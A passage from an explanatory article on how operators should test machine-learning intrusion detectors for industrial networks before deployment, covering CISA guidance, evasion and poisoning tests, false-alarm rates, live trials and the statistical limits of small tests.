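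The guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about testing, but it is voluntary. It recommends starting on equipment built for tests, moving to realistic equipment outside production, and only then testing in the live system. It also advises operators to probe the AI regularly for weaknesses, include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models, compare the number of false positives with the number of real events, and decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they switch back to a system without it.

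The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are designed mainly for office IT, not industrial equipment. Their guidance covers many uses of AI, such as predicting when a generator will need repairs, so it gives no target for an intrusion detector, and operators who want one have to set it themselves.

### What a pre-deployment test should cover

A useful test has to answer separate questions about the new network, the attacker and the consequences of an error.

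| Part of the test | What the tester does | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|
| New network | Runs the detector on traffic from the site where it will work, with attacks at a realistic share | Detection rate for each type of attack, false-positive rate and alerts per day |
| Shortcuts | Removes duplicates and identifying features such as ports, then repeats the test | Change in each rate |
| Evasion | Tries altered traffic in an isolated laboratory and checks that each attack still works | Detection rate at several levels of access and effort |
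| Deliberate false alarms | Tries harmless traffic that might look hostile to the model | Alerts raised and devices that would lose service |
| Poisoning, if the detector retrains | Adds known shares of bad training data to a copy of the detector | Detection and false-positive rates for each type of attack |
| Edge hardware | Repeats the test on the real device, under normal load and during a burst | Delay, memory use and flows left unexamined |
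| Alternative | Runs the existing rules on the same traffic | The same rates as for the learned detector |

The tester should state what the attacker knows in each evasion test. For a gateway on public sale, the test should include an attacker who has bought one and can query it in private. For an xApp, it should include an attack from another application with the permissions the operator actually grants. If the detector has a defence against manipulation, at least one tester should know how the defence works and try to get around it.

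A trial on the live network should begin with automatic blocking switched off. Analysts can estimate the false-positive rate by checking a random sample of the alerts, but they can't measure the detection rate this way, because nobody knows how many attacks the detector missed. To measure it, they need to add attacks of their own that can't harm the site. The trial should last long enough to include weekends, software updates and other events that change normal traffic.

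Small tests can give false reassurance. If a detector catches all of 100 independent attacks, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3% of such attacks. If it catches all of 300, the limit falls to about 1%. A thousand flows from a single attack session don't count as a thousand independent trials, since the detector will probably classify many of them the same way.

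The operator should set separate pass marks for alerts and automatic blocking before seeing the results. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% might be useful to a staffed security centre but unfit to disconnect medical equipment. The tester should also keep the test traffic and rerun it after every retraining, threshold change or conversion to 8-bit weights, since each can change the error rates.
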